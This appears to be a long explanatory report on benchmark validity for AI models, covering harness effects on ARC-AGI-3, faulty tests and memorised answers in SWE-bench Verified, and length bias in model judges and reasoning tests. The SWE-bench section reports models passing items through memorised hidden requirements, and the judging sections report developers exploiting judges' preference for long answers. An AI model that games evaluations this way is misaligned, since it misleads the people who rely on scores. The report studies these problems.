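The adapter helped some models more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard harness but by 2.5 with the adapter. Some narrowing was inevitable because no score can exceed 100%. The three models with both scores stayed in the same order, but the table has no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so it does not show whether that model would keep its lead. Fable 5.2's 81.2% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% because the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter.

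The Decoder covered OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two extra settings, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's 38.3% is higher than the 30.16% that Strands Agents, which makes a software toolkit for agents, reports for Opus 5 without a custom harness. But Sol's score relied on the new settings, and the two scores may also come from different games. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize uses for its verified results. Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands toolkit. These figures don't establish which model is better at the games.

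### Choosing between the scores

The standard score is useful for comparing models from different developers under the same minimal conditions. The adapter score is more useful to somebody who will run the model with its developer's memory features on. GPT-6 Astra's best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for its best standard run.

The same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage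 with it.

As with rewording, which score to use depends on the construct. The standard score is relevant if the construct includes deciding what to write down for later. The adapter score is better evidence of the ability to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning without supplying any knowledge of the games. The adapter setup is also closer to the human test, since people remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A harness that lets the model run code is less comparable to the human test, because the human players had no such tool.

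GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are therefore good evidence that it can learn games of this kind (100%), but that it does so less reliably when it has to rely on its own notes (70.3%). Neither score establishes general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, its best score with the adapter. ARC Prize does not accept that conclusion, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

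Someone assessing danger may need a third figure, the best score that anyone can get from the model with any software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the problems in one coding benchmark, depending on the harness. A test with the weakest harness would have badly underestimated what the model could help people do. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an open model, compressed to run on limited hardware, that reached 75.56% on a competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component. The figure is not directly comparable with the verified scores above, but it shows how much a system built around a model can achieve.

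The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes domain-specific harnesses from the official leaderboard and gives them a separate one. It predicts that the most general ideas will end up inside the developers' own products. Step-by-step written reasoning, for example, started as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A score for "the model alone" may therefore include what people would have called a harness a few years earlier.

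### SWE-bench Verified and memorised answers

Memorisation is harder to study because outsiders rarely know what data a developer used for training. The most direct test is to give the models new questions of the same difficulty, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

Researchers can also compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar items within a benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the items most and least similar to training data. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, since common programming problems are often easy.

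SWE-bench Verified had both memorised answers and faulty tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. The items are real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects, and the model cannot see the tests that its code must pass. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 items, with three assigned to each, and discarded any item that even one of them considered seriously flawed. This removed 68.3% of the items, and 500 of the rest became the new benchmark.

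With the best harness OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new items were easier on average, but scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty. This suggests that the screening removed items that were unfair rather than merely hard.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

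- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not requested. One item described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

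This amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 items. If those 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI describes the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 items.

Faulty tests alone would mostly lower every model's score, but they can give an advantage to models that have memorised the answers. Suppose two models each solve 350 of the 418 remaining items, and one also passes 30 faulty ones because it has memorised their hidden requirements. The first scores 70% and the second 76%, although they are equally good at fixing bugs from a description.

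There is evidence that this happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one item, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each item for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some items. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code verbatim. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have given hints, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for them.

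The probe is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how many points exposure added. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate the effect on scores. Its claim that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure is therefore plausible but not well quantified. The decision to stop reporting the benchmark was still reasonable, because faulty tests left little room to distinguish the best models. METR found that the tests also erred in the other direction, passing many changes that maintainers rejected.

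OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Some evaluators still use the older benchmark with changes. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI calls the benchmark "flawed" but reports results on 484 of the 500 items. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ even for the same model.

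Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the items that passed review. The second score would show whether the faults had changed the ranking or only lowered everyone's results. Outsiders can calculate it only if they know which items are faulty, and OpenAI did not publish those labels for either benchmark.

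## Response length when a model judges the answers

When a judge model scores open-ended answers, such as advice or a letter, it may give an answer a higher score just for being long. Length here means the length of the text the judge reads, including any explanation, but not reasoning that the answering model writes privately beforehand.

### Pairwise judging and the win rate

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same request. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests, compares each tested model with a fixed baseline, a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, written as a percentage. If the probabilities for four requests are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the win rate is 60%.

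A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and swapping the two models changes a win rate of 60% to 40%. A win rate is only meaningful for a particular baseline and judge, since the same model could win 60% of comparisons with a weak baseline and 20% with a strong one.

AlpacaEval shows the two answers in random order, because judges may favour whichever comes first. It originally had no correction for length, because its designers had found that people had a similar preference for longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this became a problem when the benchmark became a public leaderboard. Developers could then gain a great deal by exploiting the judge's preferences, probably more than they could have with human judges.

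### Three roles for length

Suppose a model writes longer answers than the baseline and has a win rate of 60%. Length could contribute to this result in several ways.

Response length could be a confound when a model judges the answers. We want to compare the content of the answers, but they also differ in length, and the judge rewards length separately from content. Adjusting for length means comparing the answers as if they were equally long, which removes length as an alternative explanation for a 60% win rate.

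Length could also be a mediator, meaning that the model's training leads it to write longer answers, which the judge then prefers because of their length. The 60% is then a correct measure of the total effect of using this model instead of the baseline, and the length-adjusted figure is a correct measure of the direct effect, which is the part that doesn't pass through length.

In strict statistical usage, a confounder influences both variables whose relationship we are studying. Length can't influence which model wrote an answer, so "mediator" is more accurate when we compare two models. "Confound" fits better when we ask whether good content caused the verdict.

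Finally, longer answers could deserve higher scores, because they can carry more information. Somebody with a leaking tap may need five steps and a warning to turn off the water, which won't fit in one sentence. Adjusting for length would then remove some of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

All three could apply to the same answer, and each would produce a correlation between length and winning. To tell them apart, researchers have to change an answer's length without changing its information, or compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

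### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator. They ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here σ is the function that item response theory uses to turn any number into a probability. The terms are:

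- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b.
- The length term is φ × tanh(D / s). D is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how much length matters for this pair of models. The function tanh flattens out, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, so each extra paragraph counts for less.
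- The instruction term, (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ, allows for the fact that some requests are harder than others for the baseline. Here γₓ describes the request, and the ψ values describe how strongly it affects each model.

They estimate γₓ from all the models on the leaderboard together and the remaining numbers separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. A mild penalty on φ reduces how much the regression attributes poor answers to their length.

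The next step is to set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability for every request. The average of the new probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

In an invented example, the instruction term for one request is zero and the model term is −0.2, so the tested model is slightly weaker than the baseline. Its answer is one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8, which makes the length term 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.41, and σ(0.41) gives a 60% chance of winning. The adjustment removes the length term, which lowers the chance to σ(−0.2), or 45%.

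Whether 45% is the better figure depends on what the extra text contained. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.61 came from useful detail and 0.36 from padding. Removing only the padding would leave −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, or a 51% chance of winning. The regression can't separate the two because its only information about the extra text is its length.

The length-adjusted figure is also less certain when the two models' answers rarely have similar lengths. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, there are few comparisons at equal length, and the result depends heavily on the assumed relationship between length and the judge's preference.

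### Testing the adjustment

To test whether a developer could still raise a score by making answers wordier, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates for four of the models.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Raw: gap in points | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: verbose | Adjusted: gap in points |
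|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |

Adjustment shrank the gap between concise and verbose answers from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the gap fell only from 14 and 15 points to about 12. Both models' rates rose after adjustment, however, so the gap shrank more as a proportion of the rate. The models also wrote answers without any length instruction. Across models, the standard deviation over the three kinds of answer fell from about 25% of the average rate to 10%.

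The remaining movement may be legitimate, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and a good measure of quality should then fall. The test shows that the adjustment reduces sensitivity to length, but it doesn't show how much sensitivity is appropriate.

The researchers also compared the benchmark with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Among 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the adjustment for length. The increase had a p-value of 0.07, calculated by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data), which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Two simpler corrections were also tested. Averaging a model's win rate when its answer was longer with its win rate when it was shorter gave a correlation of 0.95, and dividing the win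 rate by a function of length gave 0.96.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. Several open models that wrote long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues found the largest losses among open models trained on preference judgements, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias towards long answers, deliberately or not.

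Adjusting for length brought the scores closer to Arena votes, which suggests that the judge favored long answers on this leaderboard more than human voters did. Those voters could also favor length, so the closer agreement does not show that the adjusted score measures content alone. Answers without any real content have also won under length control, so a high adjusted win rate does not guarantee quality.

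### Stating the desired length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, argues that adjusting for length doesn't address the underlying ambiguity. If a request doesn't specify a length, there is no correct length to adjust to. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages.

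Researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied the limits. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of this variation could reflect real differences in usefulness, but a developer can still gain several points by finding the length that scores best.

Their alternative is to put a word limit in each request. They set the limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models and use that answer as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and one within it can't win by being longer than the baseline.

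Adding word limits changed the order of the models. On the ordinary benchmark, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a length-controlled win rate of 55.0%, and Llama 3 70B had 34.4%. With word limits, Llama led by 38.5% to 29.2%. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of requests and Llama on 10.2%. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit shows that GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit, and Llama about 43%. Llama's lead therefore came from keeping to the limit more often. That matters to someone who needs text to fit a phone screen, but it is a different construct from the general quality of the answers.

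### Comparing answers within length bands

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length is partly a sign of quality. They divide quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds given the request.

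One experiment compared GPT-4's answer with the same answer pasted three times in a row. The tripled answer won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to ordinary ones with a similar information mass, which is measured using entropy. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate. Extra words alone weren't enough to win, at least with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But entropy doesn't measure whether the added information is true or wanted, so some of the benefit of longer answers may still have been undeserved.

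Their alternative benchmark, AdapAlpaca, controls length before the judge sees the answers. GPT-4 writes five baseline answers to each request, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a tested answer of 350 words with the baseline from the 200–400 band.

People also compared the answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the tested answers in the table under three instructions. Each figure is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, except in the last two columns, where the comparison is with the baseline from the same band.

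| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, within bands | Judge, within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People strongly preferred detailed answers to concise ones. Between the top two rows, the win rate based on people's choices rose by 51 points and the judge's raw win rate rose by 50, so in this experiment the judge's ratings favored detail no more than people's did. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 19 points. For the instruction in the bottom row, it showed no improvement over GPT-4's ordinary answers, although people preferred the answers given under that instruction two-thirds of the time.

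Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, which is fair if the benchmark is meant to predict people's choices. But the length-controlled rate estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long, so a gap between it and people's unadjusted choices isn't necessarily an error. It is better to compare people and the judge on the same pairs. They differed by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the original pairs and by about one point or less within length bands, which suggests that unequal lengths caused some of their disagreement.

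Length bands group together answers of very different lengths, such as 20 and 190 words. The baseline also changes from band to band, and GPT-4 may have padded its answers to reach 800 words, so a 55% win rate in one band may not be comparable to 55% in another.

The length bands can still help interpret an improvement. Training the 70-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 on preference judgements increased the average length of its answers from 184 to 267 words. Its raw win rate rose by 8.3 points, and its win rate within bands rose by 7.0. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained when the judge compared answers of similar length, so longer answers don't seem to explain all of it.

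### Style adjustment on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena used a similar regression to adjust its rankings, which are based on people's votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the Arena at the time, published the adjusted rankings in August 2024. The usual ranking came from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and estimates the chance that A beats B as σ(β_A − β_B). The adjusted version adds terms inside σ for the differences in answer length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, each with its own coefficient. The β values estimated with these terms included give the new ranking.

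In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measure the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had a much larger effect on votes than any formatting feature. After adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

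Li and colleagues call length a confounder, but acknowledge that this is partly a matter of interpretation. On a reasoning question, for example, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. The regression could then attribute votes to length when they were due to the reasoning. They planned randomised trials to separate the two effects.

The Arena's adjustment also differs from AlpacaEval's because it uses one length coefficient for all models. Suppose one model's answers are longer because they include useful examples, which voters reward, and another's are longer because they repeat the question, which voters get nothing from. The regression deducts the same amount from both models for the same extra length, which is too much for the first and may be too little for the second.

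Other rankings based on people's votes have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. LMArena, as the Arena was later called, extended its method to the emotional tone of answers. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found two more biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, though this method can only correct for influences that somebody has thought to look for.

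### How much length preference remains in 2026

Recent studies disagree about whether judge models still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, the Pearson correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge.

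Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a more direct test. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, and each judge compared the original with the expansion. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it would be 0 for a judge with no overall preference. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the other study:

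| Judge | Length–verdict correlation on MT-Bench | Net preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since the judges are the same, the difference must come from the answers or the method. MT-Bench answers vary in quality as well as length. If some long answers are rambling or wrong, a judge may mark them down for that while still favouring the longer of two equally good answers, and the correlation could come out near zero. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to a single set of judging instructions. The finding suggests that length doesn't dominate verdicts on ordinary answers, but it doesn't rule out a preference for padding.

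The expansion test is better evidence of such a preference, but with 50 pairs its margin of error is roughly 0.25, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and the two Gemini judges may have favored its style. People did not judge these pairs, and some readers might have found the elaboration helpful.

Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test, so the result is little evidence that Llama and Gemini detected the missing content. It is good evidence that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did, because they showed no general preference for longer answers.

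More capable judges seem to be harder to influence with padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured its effect on the verdicts. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 models. Judges that compare answers about images may be less resistant. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more easily than a change in the order of the answers.

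Most of this evidence concerns short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, note that answers in earlier tests of judges average under 500 tokens, and they built a benchmark whose answers average about 9,250. The judges' accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for checking worked solutions, but not for creative writing or medical reviews.

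The researchers also describe a case in which an answer's length and breadth seem to have misled a judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

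Changing the judge's instructions does not reliably reduce its preference for longer answers. None of the methods Soumik compared, including scoring rubrics and step-by-step analysis, reduced this preference in every judge. A separate score for conciseness may not help either, since judges often rank answers nearly the same way on every criterion. Adding more judges won't remove a preference they share. Anyone who relies on a judge can at least measure its preference by padding some answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

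### Whether people share the preference

People prefer longer answers in many comparisons, as the Arena votes and the human verdicts collected by Hu and colleagues show. But some of the longer answers in both sets also contain more information, so these results don't establish that people like padding. The low human score for the catalyst answer suggests that careful readers can give less credit for coverage alone than a judge model does.

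To test the effect of formatting, Soumik had two people and five model judges compare 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used headings, bold text or lists. People chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between people and most of the judges is large. A similar experiment with padded answers would show how far people share the judges' preference for length.

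Even when people and model judges both prefer longer answers, that preference may be a poor guide to quality. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* points out that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which human evaluators may miss on difficult tasks. If a benchmark is meant to predict which answers users will choose, its score should reflect their preference for length, but if it is meant to measure accuracy, someone has to check the facts, because neither raw nor length-adjusted win rates measure accuracy.

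## Response length in reasoning tests with checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, software can compare a model's final answer with a stored one, so padding does not raise the score. Length still matters, because models that reason in writing work out much of the answer in the text itself. For these tests, length usually means all the tokens a model generates, including its written reasoning.

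### Why accuracy can rise and fall with length

Each extra token gives a model another round of computation, and the model can use what it has already written, such as an intermediate result. Longer reasoning can therefore make a right answer more likely. But models also write longer answers to harder problems, which they more often get wrong. Most tests limit the number of tokens, so a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit for that problem.

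Here are two invented models, each tested on equal numbers of easy and hard problems:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 200 tokens, 90% right | 800 tokens, 30% right | 500 tokens, 60% right |
| Model L | 1,000 tokens, 98% right | 6,000 tokens, 60% right | 3,500 tokens, 79% right |

The model that writes more is the more accurate of the two. But within each model, longer answers are more often wrong, because each model writes more on hard problems.

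Studies that compare models disagree about whether more capable models write more or less. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics and found that more capable models wrote longer reasoning. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, report that larger and more capable models generally write less, and that models of similar accuracy can differ more than 26-fold in average length. The choice of models may explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, some with reasoning training and some without, and such training tends to raise both length and accuracy. Among models that all reason at length, the more capable ones may take fewer unnecessary steps.

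A model's wrong answers are usually longer than its right ones. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found this in most of the models it examined, and choosing the shortest of several answers consistently beat choosing the longest. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into ten groups by length. As length increased, accuracy fell gradually for QwQ-32B, by about 27 points, and more steeply for DeepSeek-R1. It hardly changed for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose longest tenth of answers were 84.4% correct.

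Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. *Re²* (2026) collected 128 answers to each problem, and for a given problem the shorter ones were typically more likely to be right. Most of the wrong answers went wrong early. When the model continued from the first 20% of a wrong answer, its chance of success was already much lower. In such cases the mistake causes the extra length, because the model has difficulty recovering from it. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters mainly on problems a model solves some of the time, and makes little difference on those that are very easy or very hard for it. On the problems the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers.

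A link between longer answers and errors does not imply that making a model write less would improve its score. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on questions about the structure of molecules. Wrong answers were longer on average for each of the ten best models. Yet raising the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS 120B from medium to high increased its accuracy from 26.5% to 47.5%. The same change increased the accuracy of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B from 27.2% to 35.7%.

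### Length as a predictor of errors

If long answers are more often wrong, length alone can be used to predict which answers are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well this works with 74,944 answers from eight open models. On MATH-500, the AUC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Shorter answers were evidently more likely to be correct, since Althoubi notes that long answers without a readable option, which count as wrong, inflate some of the multiple-choice figures.

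The average AUC was 0.872 for the four models that reasoned and 0.878 for the four that did not, so reasoning training did not explain the link. Althoubi had predicted a stronger link in the models that reasoned. The answer format mattered more. The AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Althoubi's explanation is that length tracks difficulty over a wide range in competition mathematics and varies much less in multiple-choice tests.

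Length can also make other measures look informative. A count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 were correct, with an AUC of 0.807. But long answers contain more words of every kind. Althoubi fitted a regression that predicted the hedging count from length, then kept only the hedging above or below the predicted amount. The AUC of this remainder was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, so the original result doesn't show that the model's expressions of doubt reveal its errors.

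In Althoubi's study, the raw count of hedges therefore added nothing useful beyond length. Models may still hedge more when they struggle, since struggling also makes them write more. A simpler correction, dividing the count by length, left an AUC of 0.611. That correction assumes that hedging grows in proportion to length, so it may not have removed all of length's influence.

### Partial correlation and regression on length

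Partial correlation is the simplest way to ask whether two measures remain related once length is held constant. For measures x and y and length z, the formula is:

r(xy, given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate 0.70 across models, and each correlates 0.60 with the logarithm of response length. Controlling for log length, the correlation between the benchmarks is (0.70 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.53. Some of their agreement could come from a shared advantage for models that write more, but most of it remains.

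The same method can be applied to other kinds of length. The known-groups test in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* did not establish whether its complexity scores mostly reflected scenario length. With the intended level of complexity held constant, the partial correlation between score and text length was 0.86, meaning that the two shared about 74% of their remaining variance. A complex situation may need more words to describe, but these results offer little evidence that the scores measure anything a word count would miss.

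Regression on length, which Althoubi used for hedging words, gives a similar adjustment. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how much adjusting for length can change a conclusion. They studied models' internal states, not their accuracy. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes with each token, so they treated it as a point moving along a path. They measured the path's directness, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the total distance travelled.

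On 500 competitive programming problems from Codeforces, adjusting for length reversed the correlation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the model's path. The median correlation for six reasoning models was −0.73 before the adjustment and +0.41 after the researchers removed the part of directness that the logarithm of length predicted. Longer paths are less direct almost automatically, just as a long walk with many turns usually ends closer to its start than its total distance would suggest. For similar models without reasoning training, the adjusted correlation was −0.04. The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 with reasoning training and −0.11 without) and almost absent in logic puzzles (+0.26 and +0.24).

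Controlling for length can reverse the sign of a correlation, as the partial correlation formula shows. If length correlated 0.85 with difficulty and −0.95 with directness, controlling for it would change a raw correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness to +0.47. If length's correlation with directness were −0.85 instead, the result would be −0.03. When length is so closely correlated with both measures, the adjusted result depends heavily on how accurately the analysis describes length's effect. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four kinds of correction for the programming problems, and the gap between reasoning models and the others persisted under all of them, although its size varied.

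### Dividing up a 12-point lead

Suppose models with reasoning training lead models without it by 12 points on a benchmark, and write 8,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. Suppose also that accuracy rises by 3 points each time length doubles. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens takes three doublings, so length accounts for 9 points:

adjusted lead = 12 − 3 × log₂(8,000 / 1,000) = 12 − 9 = 3 points

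Whether the 9 points are an artefact depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that reasoning training makes models better at solving problems, all 12 points count, because length is a mediator, one of the ways the training works. The 3 points are closer to the right figure if the claim is that trained models take better steps, not just more steps. Someone who pays by the token may care about both the 12 points and the eightfold cost.

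Not every model could write 8,000 useful tokens if allowed. A model without training in long reasoning might repeat itself or stop early. It could instead answer eight times, with the most common answer counted, but Althoubi's results suggest that this does not fully make up the difference. On MATH-500, the four models that did not reason scored between 84.4% and 90.2% with one answer, and voting over eight answers added an average of 3.5 points. The best of them would need to gain 4.6 points to match the weakest reasoning model's single-answer score of 94.8%. The comparison is rough because the total numbers of tokens were not equal.

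But some of the extra length may contribute nothing. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to leave out reasoning that seemed redundant. Its average response length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered the original model's accuracy somewhat, because its answers on the hardest benchmark averaged 7,737 tokens. The result is still good evidence that a model can keep most of its ability with far less text.

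The figure of 3 points per doubling needs as much care as the subtraction. If the researchers estimate it by comparing answers within one model, it may well be negative, since wrong answers tend to be longer. With a slope of −2, the adjusted lead would grow from 12 points to 18. If they fit one line through both groups and ignore the training, the line absorbs much of the difference between the groups. When nearly all the variation in length is between the groups, the slope approaches 12 / 3 = 4 points per doubling, and the lead disappears. Including group membership in the regression avoids this second problem:

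score = a + b × log₂(length) + c × (1 if trained, 0 if not) + error

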